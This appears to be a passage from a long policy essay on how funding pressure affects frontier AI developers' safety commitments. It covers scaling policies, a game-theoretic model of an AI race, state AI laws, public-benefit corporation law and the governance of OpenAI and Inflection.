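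Another possible cause is that the promise was becoming difficult to keep. In 2023 a pause was a remote possibility. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was getting harder to be sure. Crossing that threshold would not necessarily have forced a pause, because Anthropic already had the security required at that level. But the next threshold required protection against government hackers, and security reviews reported in December found Anthropic highly vulnerable to them.

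Critics saw the change as a broken promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. That conclusion goes too far, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and later delayed training its next frontier model until at least January 2027, although the policy probably did not require it to. But outsiders can no longer work out in advance when the company will stop, and if funding fell, this would make it easier for financial pressure to influence the decision.

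### OpenAI's provision about rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, classed risks as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this version on 15 April 2025. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Before doing so it would have to meet four conditions:

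- confirm that the risks had really changed
- announce the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's

OpenAI presented this as a way to respond to changes at the frontier of AI. Its reasoning resembles that in Anthropic's footnote. If a terrorist can already get dangerous instructions from a rival's model, blocking them in ChatGPT prevents less harm. But it probably still prevents some, because many ChatGPT users would not look for a less restricted model. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism.

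If every developer followed the fourth condition, they could not keep undercutting one another, because two developers can't each be more protective than the other. But a single careless developer that didn't follow it could still set a low standard, and OpenAI would only have to stay slightly above it. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, after its model Astra came close to a critical threshold for hacking ability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds an overhead of about 20% of computing power. OpenAI accepted this overhead shortly before it sought $30 billion. An overhead of this size would be tempting to cut.

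The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI insists that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### A model of the race

Economists and philosophers have long worried that competition could lead developers to skimp on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this risk mathematically, with n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

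Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Capability mostly decides who wins when μ is large, but when μ is small, a team can easily overtake others by taking fewer precautions.

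A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. So the benefit of cutting safety is εse/μ.

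The cost is ε/n, which is the added risk of disaster multiplied by the team's chance of being the winner. Teams keep cutting until the benefit no longer exceeds the cost. This happens at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if μ is at least as large as en. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With μ = 1, the results are:

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
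| 3 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity both make a disaster more likely, except that adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams but 1.3% with five. This is because only weak teams cut corners in this version, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

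If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Anthropic's promise to delay only while it is clearly ahead similarly makes its caution depend on its lead. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capability. AI developers are far from that situation because they publish their models' test scores.

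### How a funding squeeze would change the race

If a fall in investment removed competitors and nothing else changed, the race would become safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with an enmity of 0.5, going from five teams to three cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 33%. Teams could also merge, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging. A cloud company that bought a struggling developer and combined it with its own AI team would have the same effect.

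But the surviving developers might become more desperate. The owners of a developer with large debts and little cash may get nothing whether it loses the race or causes a disaster, which is an enmity of 1 in the model. A developer with plenty of money can lose the race and still have a valuable business, so its enmity is lower. If a fall in investment reduced five teams to three but raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster would rise from 60% to 67%. That chance depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so going from five teams to three makes the race safer only if enmity grows by less than two thirds.

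The effect on safety also depends on which developer runs short of money. In autumn 2026, OpenAI missed its fundraising target while Alphabet and Anthropic were well funded. If the second-placed developer loses its funding, the leader's advantage grows and it has more room to take precautions, but if the leader runs short, its rivals catch up and it has more reason to hurry.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes one race with one winner, whereas real developers release new AI systems every few months and several can prosper at once. It also assumes that the winning team loses everything it could have gained if there is a disaster, but a company that could never pay for the harm it caused might do much better than that by taking the risk.

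Still, going by the model, a mild fall in investment could be more dangerous than a severe one. The shortfall of 2026 put one leading developer under more pressure without forcing any out of the race, which should make the race slightly more dangerous. A crash that left only two or three rich companies might make it safer, provided they did not fear for their survival.

### Calls to slow down together

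If competition is the problem, an agreement to slow down could help, because no developer would fall behind its rivals by being careful. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the development of its most advanced models. Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported him. Around the same time, Altman said that OpenAI would not list its shares that year.

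In *三巨头支持“放缓”、OpenAI推迟IPO！社区热议*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, 张 relays an argument by the CNBC journalist Deirdre Bosa that such promises are hard to reconcile with the companies' valuations, because investors paid high prices in the expectation of rapid progress. Freely available models are not far behind, so a leading developer that slows down could soon have little to sell that customers can't get for less. Bosa thought it would be very hard to tell shareholders that the company needed to slow its growth.

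Prices moved in the direction she would expect. On one trading platform, assets linked to OpenAI fell 7% and those linked to Anthropic fell 2.8%. Hornstein wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the effect on the companies' share offerings was unclear. Two months later Anthropic raised more than $100 billion, so its call to slow down evidently did not put off most investors. They may have accepted the reasons for it or doubted that anyone would slow down much.

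Some traders suspected a financial motive. Training new models is expensive, and a developer that can't afford it looks better if it says it is slowing down for safety. This explanation fits OpenAI, which was using up cash quickly, better than Anthropic. If the traders were right, a fall in investment could make an agreement to slow down easier to reach, because every developer short of money would like to spend less without falling behind. But a developer with secure income would have less reason to join, and the others might speed up again once investors returned.

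OpenAI has since argued for common rules. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety before continuing the most advanced reinforcement learning. In a later proposal, it called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with proof of adequate safeguards at each step. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves the exact threshold open. OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. Anthropic made the same argument in February to explain why it would not promise to hold back alone.

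### Duties that a company can't drop

State laws now require developers to do some safety work, however much money they have. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers must also follow the frameworks they publish and explain any significant change.

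From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will apply to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework too, but they have only 72 hours to report a serious incident. Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

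New York's threshold depends on revenue, so a developer can't escape its duties by making a loss or failing to raise money. But the threshold leaves out small companies in serious trouble. Character.AI, for example, was earning at a rate of about $64 million a year in its best month.

The fines are small for the companies the law does cover. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, about what OpenAI earns in ten minutes. The laws probably work mainly through publicity, since customers, journalists and investors can see what a company promised and whether it later changed that promise. They also entitle someone outside the company to demand safety work from it.

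However, these laws let a company decide much of what goes into its framework. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's law, but it keeps a separate Preparedness Framework, which it says includes practices that go beyond legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. A company short of money could therefore cut the voluntary practices first without breaking these laws. It could then weaken the compliance document, as long as the document still covered what the law requires and the company gave its reasons.

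The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply.

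The accord brings in auditors at least a year before Illinois requires them, but a company can leave it without breaking the law. A developer short of money would save little by dismissing its auditor but might gain a lot by ignoring one who recommended delaying a release. OpenAI expects to sell shares to the public in the first half of 2027, before Illinois requires an audit.

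## Public-benefit corporations under investor pressure

A developer can also write a duty to the public into its charter, usually by becoming a public-benefit corporation (PBC). This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both Delaware PBCs. Directors of a PBC may spend money on safety even when shareholders would rather keep it, but the law rarely forces them to.

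### What Delaware law requires

Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit, but it doesn't rank them.

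A director satisfies this duty if the decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose a developer has to save $500 million by either canceling a training run or halving safety research. If the directors study the forecasts and hear from both teams, a court would probably uphold either choice. Owning shares doesn't normally count as a conflict, so directors who would profit from the cut to safety research can vote for it.

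Directors who fail even this test may not owe damages. Delaware lets companies shield directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Unless the charter says otherwise, Delaware law does not treat a director's failure to balance the three interests as disloyalty or bad faith if the director has no conflict of interest.

The people a PBC is supposed to benefit can't sue to enforce the duty, because the directors do not owe it to them. Someone whom an AI model injures can sue over the injury, as they could with any other company, but not because the board gave safety too little weight. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue for that reason. At OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2% is worth $25 billion.

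Shareholders of a company listed on a national stock exchange can sue to enforce its public-benefit duty if together they own $2 million worth of its shares and meet the ordinary rules for shareholder lawsuits. A thousand people with $2,000 each could therefore sue a listed developer. A listing adds pressure for short-term results, but it also makes the public-benefit duty much easier to enforce. However, investors can use the same right to argue that the board is neglecting their returns, and they usually have more money at stake than people who bought shares to protect safety.

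Public-benefit corporations must report on their progress at least every two years, but only to shareholders. The board sets the goals and chooses how to measure them, and nobody outside the company has to check the result. A developer that cut safety spending a month after one report could wait 23 months before issuing the next one.

Delaware made it easier for a company to give up PBC status in 2020, when it removed the requirement for two thirds of the votes. The change now follows the same process as other charter amendments, which normally takes a proposal from the board and a majority of the voting shares. Delaware's original PBC act also gave some shareholders who objected to a change of form the right to have their shares valued and bought, but the current PBC law no longer contains this right. Since 2020, investors with 55% of the votes have been able to end a company's PBC status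 if they also elect directors who will propose it. A company can protect itself by writing a higher threshold into its charter.

Some legal scholars think the public-benefit form adds little. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports their argument that directors of ordinary companies can already take the public into account, because courts rarely second-guess a careful business decision. Scholars also doubt that the law can hold directors to account if they sacrifice the interests of the people they are supposed to consider. Very little public litigation has tested this.

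One advantage of the PBC form is that it protects directors who openly put the public ahead of profit. The board of an ordinary company can usually defend a safety test by arguing that accidents are bad for business. That argument is weakest for disasters so large that the company could not pay for the damage, because preventing them may not be profitable (the judgment-proof problem). A PBC's board can instead say that it is accepting a loss to protect other people.

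### Giving up the status: xAI and Etsy

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, started as a benefit corporation in Nevada, as Peterson reported in *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*. It later gave up that status. Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* is stricter than Delaware's law in several ways:

| | Delaware | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | At least one specific benefit | A general benefit to society and the environment, plus any specific ones |
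| Reports | Every two years, to shareholders | Every year, to shareholders and on the company's website |
| Standard for judging progress | Chosen by the board | Written by an independent organisation, but no audit required |
| Who can sue over the mission | Holders of 2% of the shares, or of $2 million worth if listed | The company, any director, holders of 2% of a class of shares, owners of 5% of a parent company, anyone the charter names |
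| Vote to give up the status | Normally a majority | Two thirds of every class of shares |

If xAI followed this law, owners of at least two thirds of every class of its shares voted to drop the status. A committed minority could have stopped them. In a company with 60 million ordinary shares and 40 million investors' shares, for example, someone with 13.4 million of the investors' shares could block the change while owning only about 13% of all shares. Such a rule protects shareholders who care about the mission from those who don't, but it can't protect the public if nearly all the shareholders want to drop the status.

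A company that gives up benefit-corporation status in Nevada must amend its charter but does not have to announce the change, so customers who never look up the charter may go on thinking that it has a legal duty to the public. The yearly public report also ends, along with the board's statement on whether the company failed to pursue its mission. The end of this reporting is probably the public's main loss, because the law never made the company pay damages for failing to create a public benefit.

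It is hard to tell whether the change made xAI less careful. It got an F in the July 2026 safety index, but it could have got the same grade without breaking a Nevada benefit corporation's duty to the public. Directors of these corporations must consider the public's interests and need not put them first unless the charter says so.

xAI did have commercial reasons to cut corners. TIME (2026) reported in May that downloads of its chatbot, Grok, had fallen by 60% since January and that more than 50 employees had left for competitors. Fewer than 1% of Grok's users paid for a subscription, compared with roughly 6% of ChatGPT's. A yearly public report would be most useful at a company in this position.

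Unlike Delaware, Nevada also lets a developer use its charter to give a named outsider with no shares, such as a university or a safety charity, the right to sue to enforce its mission. Two thirds of every class of shareholders could still vote to end the company's public-benefit status.

A PBC is a legal type of company, while B Corp certification is a label awarded by a private organisation, though people often confuse the two. Delaware lets a PBC's charter require outside certification but doesn't make this mandatory. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, gave up its B Corp certification in 2017, when it was cutting jobs and under pressure from activist investors. The timing doesn't prove that the investors caused the decision. The case is a warning about voluntary labels, but it offers little evidence of how well the legal form holds up.

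### Inflection AI: a mission without its staff

Inflection AI, founded in 2022, made Pi, a chatbot meant to be a friendly companion. Although the company was a public-benefit corporation, its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, said he wanted to build a "multi $100 billion business" and hoped to list it on the stock market, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence's $100 billion possibility* (2023). Bloomberg Law's *Inflection AI Plans Pivot After Most Employees Go to Microsoft* (2024) reports that the company raised more than $1.5 billion.

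Pi was free and never became very popular. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined Inflection in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). In February 2024, Pi ranked tenth among 14 chatbots by visits from UK users, with at most 5% of the total, and was hardly growing. Microsoft told the CMA that subscriptions were unlikely to pay for developing Inflection's models. The CMA redacted most details of Inflection's difficulties, so outsiders can't tell how close the company was to running out of money.

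On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and others. Together they made up almost all of Inflection's team. The South China Morning Post's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff* reports that Microsoft agreed to pay $620 million for a licence to Inflection's models and about $30 million for a promise not to take legal action over the hiring. Microsoft also increased its existing line of credit to Inflection. Bloomberg's source said investors would get their money back.

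Inflection's directors may well have met their duty to balance interests, since investors recovered their money and users kept Pi. But a charter binds a company's directors, and the duty does not follow employees who leave. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had in substance acquired Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots, because the team was central to the business. Microsoft is an ordinary company, so the team could continue much of the same work there without a public-benefit duty.

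Nevada requires two thirds of every class of shareholders to approve the sale of a company's assets. Even that rule might not have applied to Microsoft's deal with Inflection, because Microsoft bought a licence that left Inflection free to use its own models, and employees can resign without a shareholder vote. A developer with stricter merger rules could therefore still lose most of what makes it valuable through licences and resignations.

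What remained of Inflection turned to business customers. In Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025), its new chief executive, Sean White, said he had kept Pi free partly because the company was a PBC. He thought PBC status and a supportive board let Inflection make choices that were good for society, and that PBC status gave people a way to ask why they should trust the company. He mentioned the harm at Character.AI as an example of what to avoid.

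White has an obvious interest in making the company look trustworthy, and he also said that free users taught Inflection how people use its systems at work. Still, Inflection seems not to have turned to aggressive monetisation after its setback. It also stayed out of the race to build the largest AI systems, which White called a distraction. In this case, a developer's commercial difficulties led it to do less frontier work, although its former leaders moved to a much richer company that could continue it.

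### Takeover bids

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the gradual loss of a company's social commitments "amoral drift". By their argument, which the *Harvard Law Review* chapter explains, shareholders who care about safety can still end up selling to someone who doesn't.

Suppose a million people each own one share, worth $100, in a careful AI developer. A bidder offers $110 a share because it plans to cut safety spending. Each shareholder would give up $30 to prevent the cuts. If one of them could decide the outcome alone, they would refuse, because $30 is more than the extra $10. But a single share in a million almost never decides a takeover. A shareholder who thinks only about the effect of their own sale will accept whenever their chance of deciding the outcome is below one third. So they all sell, and each ends up $20 worse off by their own standards.

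Directors who expect a takeover bid may cut safety spending themselves, to raise the share price and deter the bidder. Hart and Zingales add that many directors wrongly believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value, so a company can drift towards putting profit first even without a bidder. A funding squeeze would make the problem worse if it lowered developers' share prices, making the companies cheaper to buy.

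Becoming a PBC should at least correct the mistaken belief. It also gives directors a reason to resist a bid on safety grounds. Nevada's law makes this explicit. It allows directors to consider a bidder's past and possible future behaviour, and requires them to consider whether the company would do better to remain independent. Delaware's PBC law doesn't mention bidders, but its balancing duty covers how directors manage the company in general. Neither law stops shareholders from electing new directors who favour the bid.

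Hart and Zingales therefore suggest stronger protections, such as giving some shares more votes than others or having a board like a charitable foundation's. Anthropic's special class of shares and OpenAI's controlling nonprofit are versions of these protections.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School object to these protections because investors in OpenAI and Anthropic provide the money but don't have the final say on how to balance profit against the mission. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) summarises their paper. Investors who worry about this would presumably pay less for the shares, which would make a shortage of money more likely. A PBC without extra protections avoids most of this objection because its shareholders choose the directors, but for the same reason it protects the public less.

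### Pressure from staff and suppliers

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that many of these protections target the wrong people. It says the main threat to a private AI developer's mission comes from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who both own a stake in the company's future profits and can cripple it by leaving. Start-ups rarely have enough cash to pay for scarce researchers and computing power, so they offer shares instead.

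An employee who receives only a salary wants a stable employer, and a supplier who is owed money wants a customer that can pay. If they hold shares, both have a reason to want the company to take more risk, as the owners did in the worked example of the hasty and careful plans.

Inflection fits this argument quite well, because Microsoft, already an investor and a lender, got what it wanted by hiring the staff and did not need to outvote anyone. The chapter relies mainly on the example of OpenAI, where employees and Microsoft helped reverse the chief executive's dismissal in 2023.

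An industry-wide fall in investment would probably shift power from employees to suppliers. Employees' threats to resign are strongest when rivals are hiring, and rivals short of money would hire less. A cloud company gains influence over a developer that falls behind on its compute commitments. Whether it would then encourage caution depends on whether it stands to lose more as a creditor or gain more as a shareholder.

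One remedy the chapter discusses is giving employees more shares if the developer meets its safety goals and avoids accidents. But safety is hard to measure, and whoever measured it would have great influence over employees' pay. Such shares also usually pay out after about three years, while some dangers might appear much later.

Another idea is to raise money with unusual kinds of debt and pay staff and suppliers in cash. With one kind, the company doesn't have to repay the loan if it meets its social goals. Suppose a developer has borrowed $1 billion on these terms and could save $100 million by cutting its safety team. If dismissing the team broke the loan's conditions, the developer would have to repay the $1 billion. This is a strong reason to keep the team, unless the company is so close to insolvency that it couldn't repay the loan anyway.

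A second kind of debt turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which reduces the existing owners' stake. This works even when the company has no cash, but owners whose shares are already nearly worthless would lose little.

The chapter's main doubt is that few investors would lend on such terms, and probably even fewer would in a slump. It concludes that people who think AI poses serious threats should not leave companies to solve the problem through private arrangements. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, also stresses that outside regulation of how companies use AI remains important.

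### When cash runs short

Becoming a PBC doesn't give safety work the kind of claim on a company's money that suppliers and lenders have. The balancing duty may not help much either, because suppliers, lenders and employees are also people whom the company's conduct materially affects. A board that cuts safety spending to pay bills and wages can therefore argue that it is balancing their interests against the public's. This argument becomes more convincing as the company gets closer to insolvency.

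If the company fails, a buyer can acquire its models without its charter by buying the assets rather than the company, as in Character.AI's sale. An ordinary company that bought the models would have no public-benefit duty, even if the previous owner did.

The public-benefit form is more useful earlier, when directors still have a choice. Suppose an investor offers $5 billion on condition that a developer drop its safety reviews. Directors can cite their legal duty to justify refusing, both in the negotiations and in court if shareholders sue, but they can probably cite it to justify accepting too.

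There is little evidence on whether PBCs treat safety differently from other companies when money is tight. The studies of airlines and workplace injuries do not cover PBCs, because their data come from before Delaware created the form in 2013. Among leading AI developers, the differences between PBCs and other companies are small. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, notes that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all claim to work for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI and Anthropic are PBCs and Google DeepMind's parent company is not, yet Google DeepMind's grade in the July 2026 safety index was the same as OpenAI's and only slightly below Anthropic's. Anthropic was already a PBC when it weakened its promise to pause training.

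A developer can use its charter to set stricter rules than the law requires of a public-benefit corporation. Delaware allows a charter to require more frequent reports, publication of those reports and certification by an outside body. The charter can also provide that a director's failure to balance the three interests may count as disloyalty or bad faith, which would make it harder to shield the director from damages. Founders are in the best position to insist on these terms while investors are competing to fund them. If funding became scarce, new investors could refuse to invest unless the terms were removed, and a simple majority of shareholder votes would normally be enough to remove them unless the charter set a higher threshold.

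## OpenAI's nonprofit control and the investors who pressed to change it

Shareholders normally choose a public-benefit corporation's directors, so they can replace directors who approve safety spending they dislike. OpenAI's investors can't do this, because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes the commercial company's directors. The charity once had a claim to all profits above a limit. Investors got that limit removed in 2025 by making billions of dollars in funding conditional on the change, but two state attorneys general insisted that the charity stay in control.

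### A limit on investors' returns

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its backers announced pledges of $1 billion, but it received only about $130 million in donations. In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) said it had set up a company that could take money from investors, because it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. The nonprofit's board controlled this company. Investors and employees had to accept in writing that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at one time, and those who did couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

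The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and everything above that went to the nonprofit. TechCrunch worked out that a $10 million investment would reach the cap at $1 billion. If the stake grew to $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $4 billion.

A cap also changes which risks are worth taking. Suppose a careful plan is certain to make the $10 million stake worth $1 billion, while a hasty plan has a one in ten chance of making it worth $20 billion and otherwise leaves it worthless. Without a cap, the hasty plan is worth $2 billion on average, twice as much as the careful one. With the cap, the investor can get at most $1 billion, so the hasty plan is worth only $100 million on average.

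But the cap makes no difference to investors whose returns would be far below it. If a careful plan would make their stake worth $100 million and a hasty plan has a one in five chance of making it worth $1 billion, the hasty plan has twice the expected value, with or without a cap. Investors in a company in financial trouble are usually in this position. The cap could discourage greedy risk-taking when OpenAI was doing very well, but it didn't discourage gambling for resurrection, which means taking long-shot risks to save a failing company.

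*Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, reports that OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and that Altman said in 2021 that the cap was by then in "single digits". A lower cap limits investors' returns sooner but makes the investment less attractive. In 2023, well before OpenAI abolished the limit, *The Economist* reported that the 100-times cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling about every four years.

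### Four days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The directors said he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). They had clear authority to dismiss him. No shareholder could vote them out, and Microsoft, which had agreed to invest about $13 billion in OpenAI, had no seat on the board.

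However, the directors needed OpenAI's employees to keep it running, and they needed Microsoft, which also supplied its computing. Employees were about to sell some of their stakes to investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead without Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had resigned in protest, and to any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to go to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman was back four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

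Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made their threat to resign believable. Anyone who resigned would otherwise have lost the share sale and had to look for work, but with the offer they could expect to carry on with the same colleagues and plenty of chips. Four months later, Microsoft used nearly the same method at Inflection, where the staff did move.

Employees had reasons to sign besides money. The directors had explained very little, many employees trusted Altman, and some may have signed because nearly everyone else had. But with the sale pending, an employee who sided with the board might lose a large sum.

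A law firm reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

The episode is therefore poor evidence of what would happen if a board stopped a dangerous release. Directors who could point to a failed safety test might keep more of the staff on their side, and delaying a model by a month threatens employees' wealth much less than losing the chief executive. Still, the directors had the legal power to act, and OpenAI's staff and main supplier overruled them anyway. Investors were eager to buy the company's shares at the time, so a board can be overruled even when its company isn't short of money.

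### Money with a deadline

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports, the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become a for-profit company and remove its cap on returns within two years. OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024, so it would probably have spent the money before investors could ask for it back.

SoftBank set a shorter deadline. In March 2025 it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but said it could cut the amount to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. The largest possible cut, $20 billion, was more than OpenAI earned in all of 2025.

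The cap had begun to matter by then. If the first investors bought in when OpenAI was worth $3 billion, they would reach 100 times their money at the $300 billion valuation SoftBank agreed to, ignoring the effect of later share sales.

The nonprofit's directors had a duty to the charity's mission, but under these conditions, the company they controlled might owe investors billions it had already spent if they refused to restructure. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a plan under which the nonprofit would own shares in a new company but no longer control it.

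The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is headquartered, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, supervise charities and had to review the plan. In May 2025, after discussions with them, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against the original plan, credits the two officials with forcing this change.

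The investors went ahead even though the charity kept control. SoftBank completed its investment in December 2025, and OpenAI raised $122 billion more in early 2026. Investors evidently cared more about removing the cap on their returns and owning ordinary shares that could one day trade on a stock market than about choosing the directors. If OpenAI needed their money more than they wanted its shares, they might insist on more control.

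### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that the newly named OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion. Microsoft has about 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest. The Foundation also has the right to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years.

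This stake is better for the charity than the old arrangement if OpenAI is moderately successful and worse if it is enormously successful. Suppose the caps had limited investors and employees to $500 billion in total. If OpenAI paid out $300 billion, the charity would have received nothing under the caps, but would receive $78 billion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the charity would have received $4.5 trillion under the caps, but would receive only $1.3 trillion from the stake. The charity would receive the same amount under either arrangement if OpenAI paid out about $676 billion.

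The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object to the restructuring. The table shows the ones that matter most for safety. Most of the public evidence comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates who opposed the restructuring.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Public evidence by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them | The Foundation still holds the special shares that carry this power |
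| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission | OpenAI has not explained which decisions count |
| Model releases | The Foundation's safety committee can demand safeguards or halt a release | Two formal requests for a delay |
| Major changes | The Foundation must approve a sale of important assets, a change of mission, or new shares with votes on directors | No sign that OpenAI has bypassed the Foundation |
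| Staff for the Foundation | The company provides them free of charge | No sign of anyone dedicated to overseeing the company |
| Reports on the mission | At least one a year, open to the public | None by September 2026, when the first was nearly due |

OpenAI's charter sets a much stricter rule for safety decisions than the duty to balance competing interests in ordinary public-benefit law. Directors can't shorten a safety test because investors want a faster release. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan, but described any such restructuring as contrary to the charity's purpose.

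How much the rule protects the public depends on what counts as a safety decision. Releasing a model that can help someone hack a power grid obviously does. Moving chips from safety research to paying customers, or making ChatGPT's ads harder to ignore, could be treated as ordinary business decisions, and the directors could then consider shareholders' returns. OpenAI separately agreed to keep reducing risks to teenagers and others, which might cover some kinds of aggressive monetisation. But a company short of money would probably change its budgets and products first, and the rule is least clear there.

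Directors could also argue that the mission requires money. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director who thinks OpenAI is more careful than its rivals might conclude that it must keep up with them, and that it can't do so without releasing its next model early. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it stopped promising to pause even if its rivals didn't.

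OpenAI's published principles include one promise to put the mission ahead of the company. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI says it will stop competing with the project and help it. A developer running out of money would give up less by keeping this promise, since it might lose the race anyway. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has given little indication of how it now regards the commitment.

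To monitor OpenAI, the attorneys general meet its leaders regularly and can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The Foundation must also give them 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to a reduction in its own powers. That is enough time to ask a court to stop a deal, though it is short for examining one worth many billions.

### Musk's lawsuit

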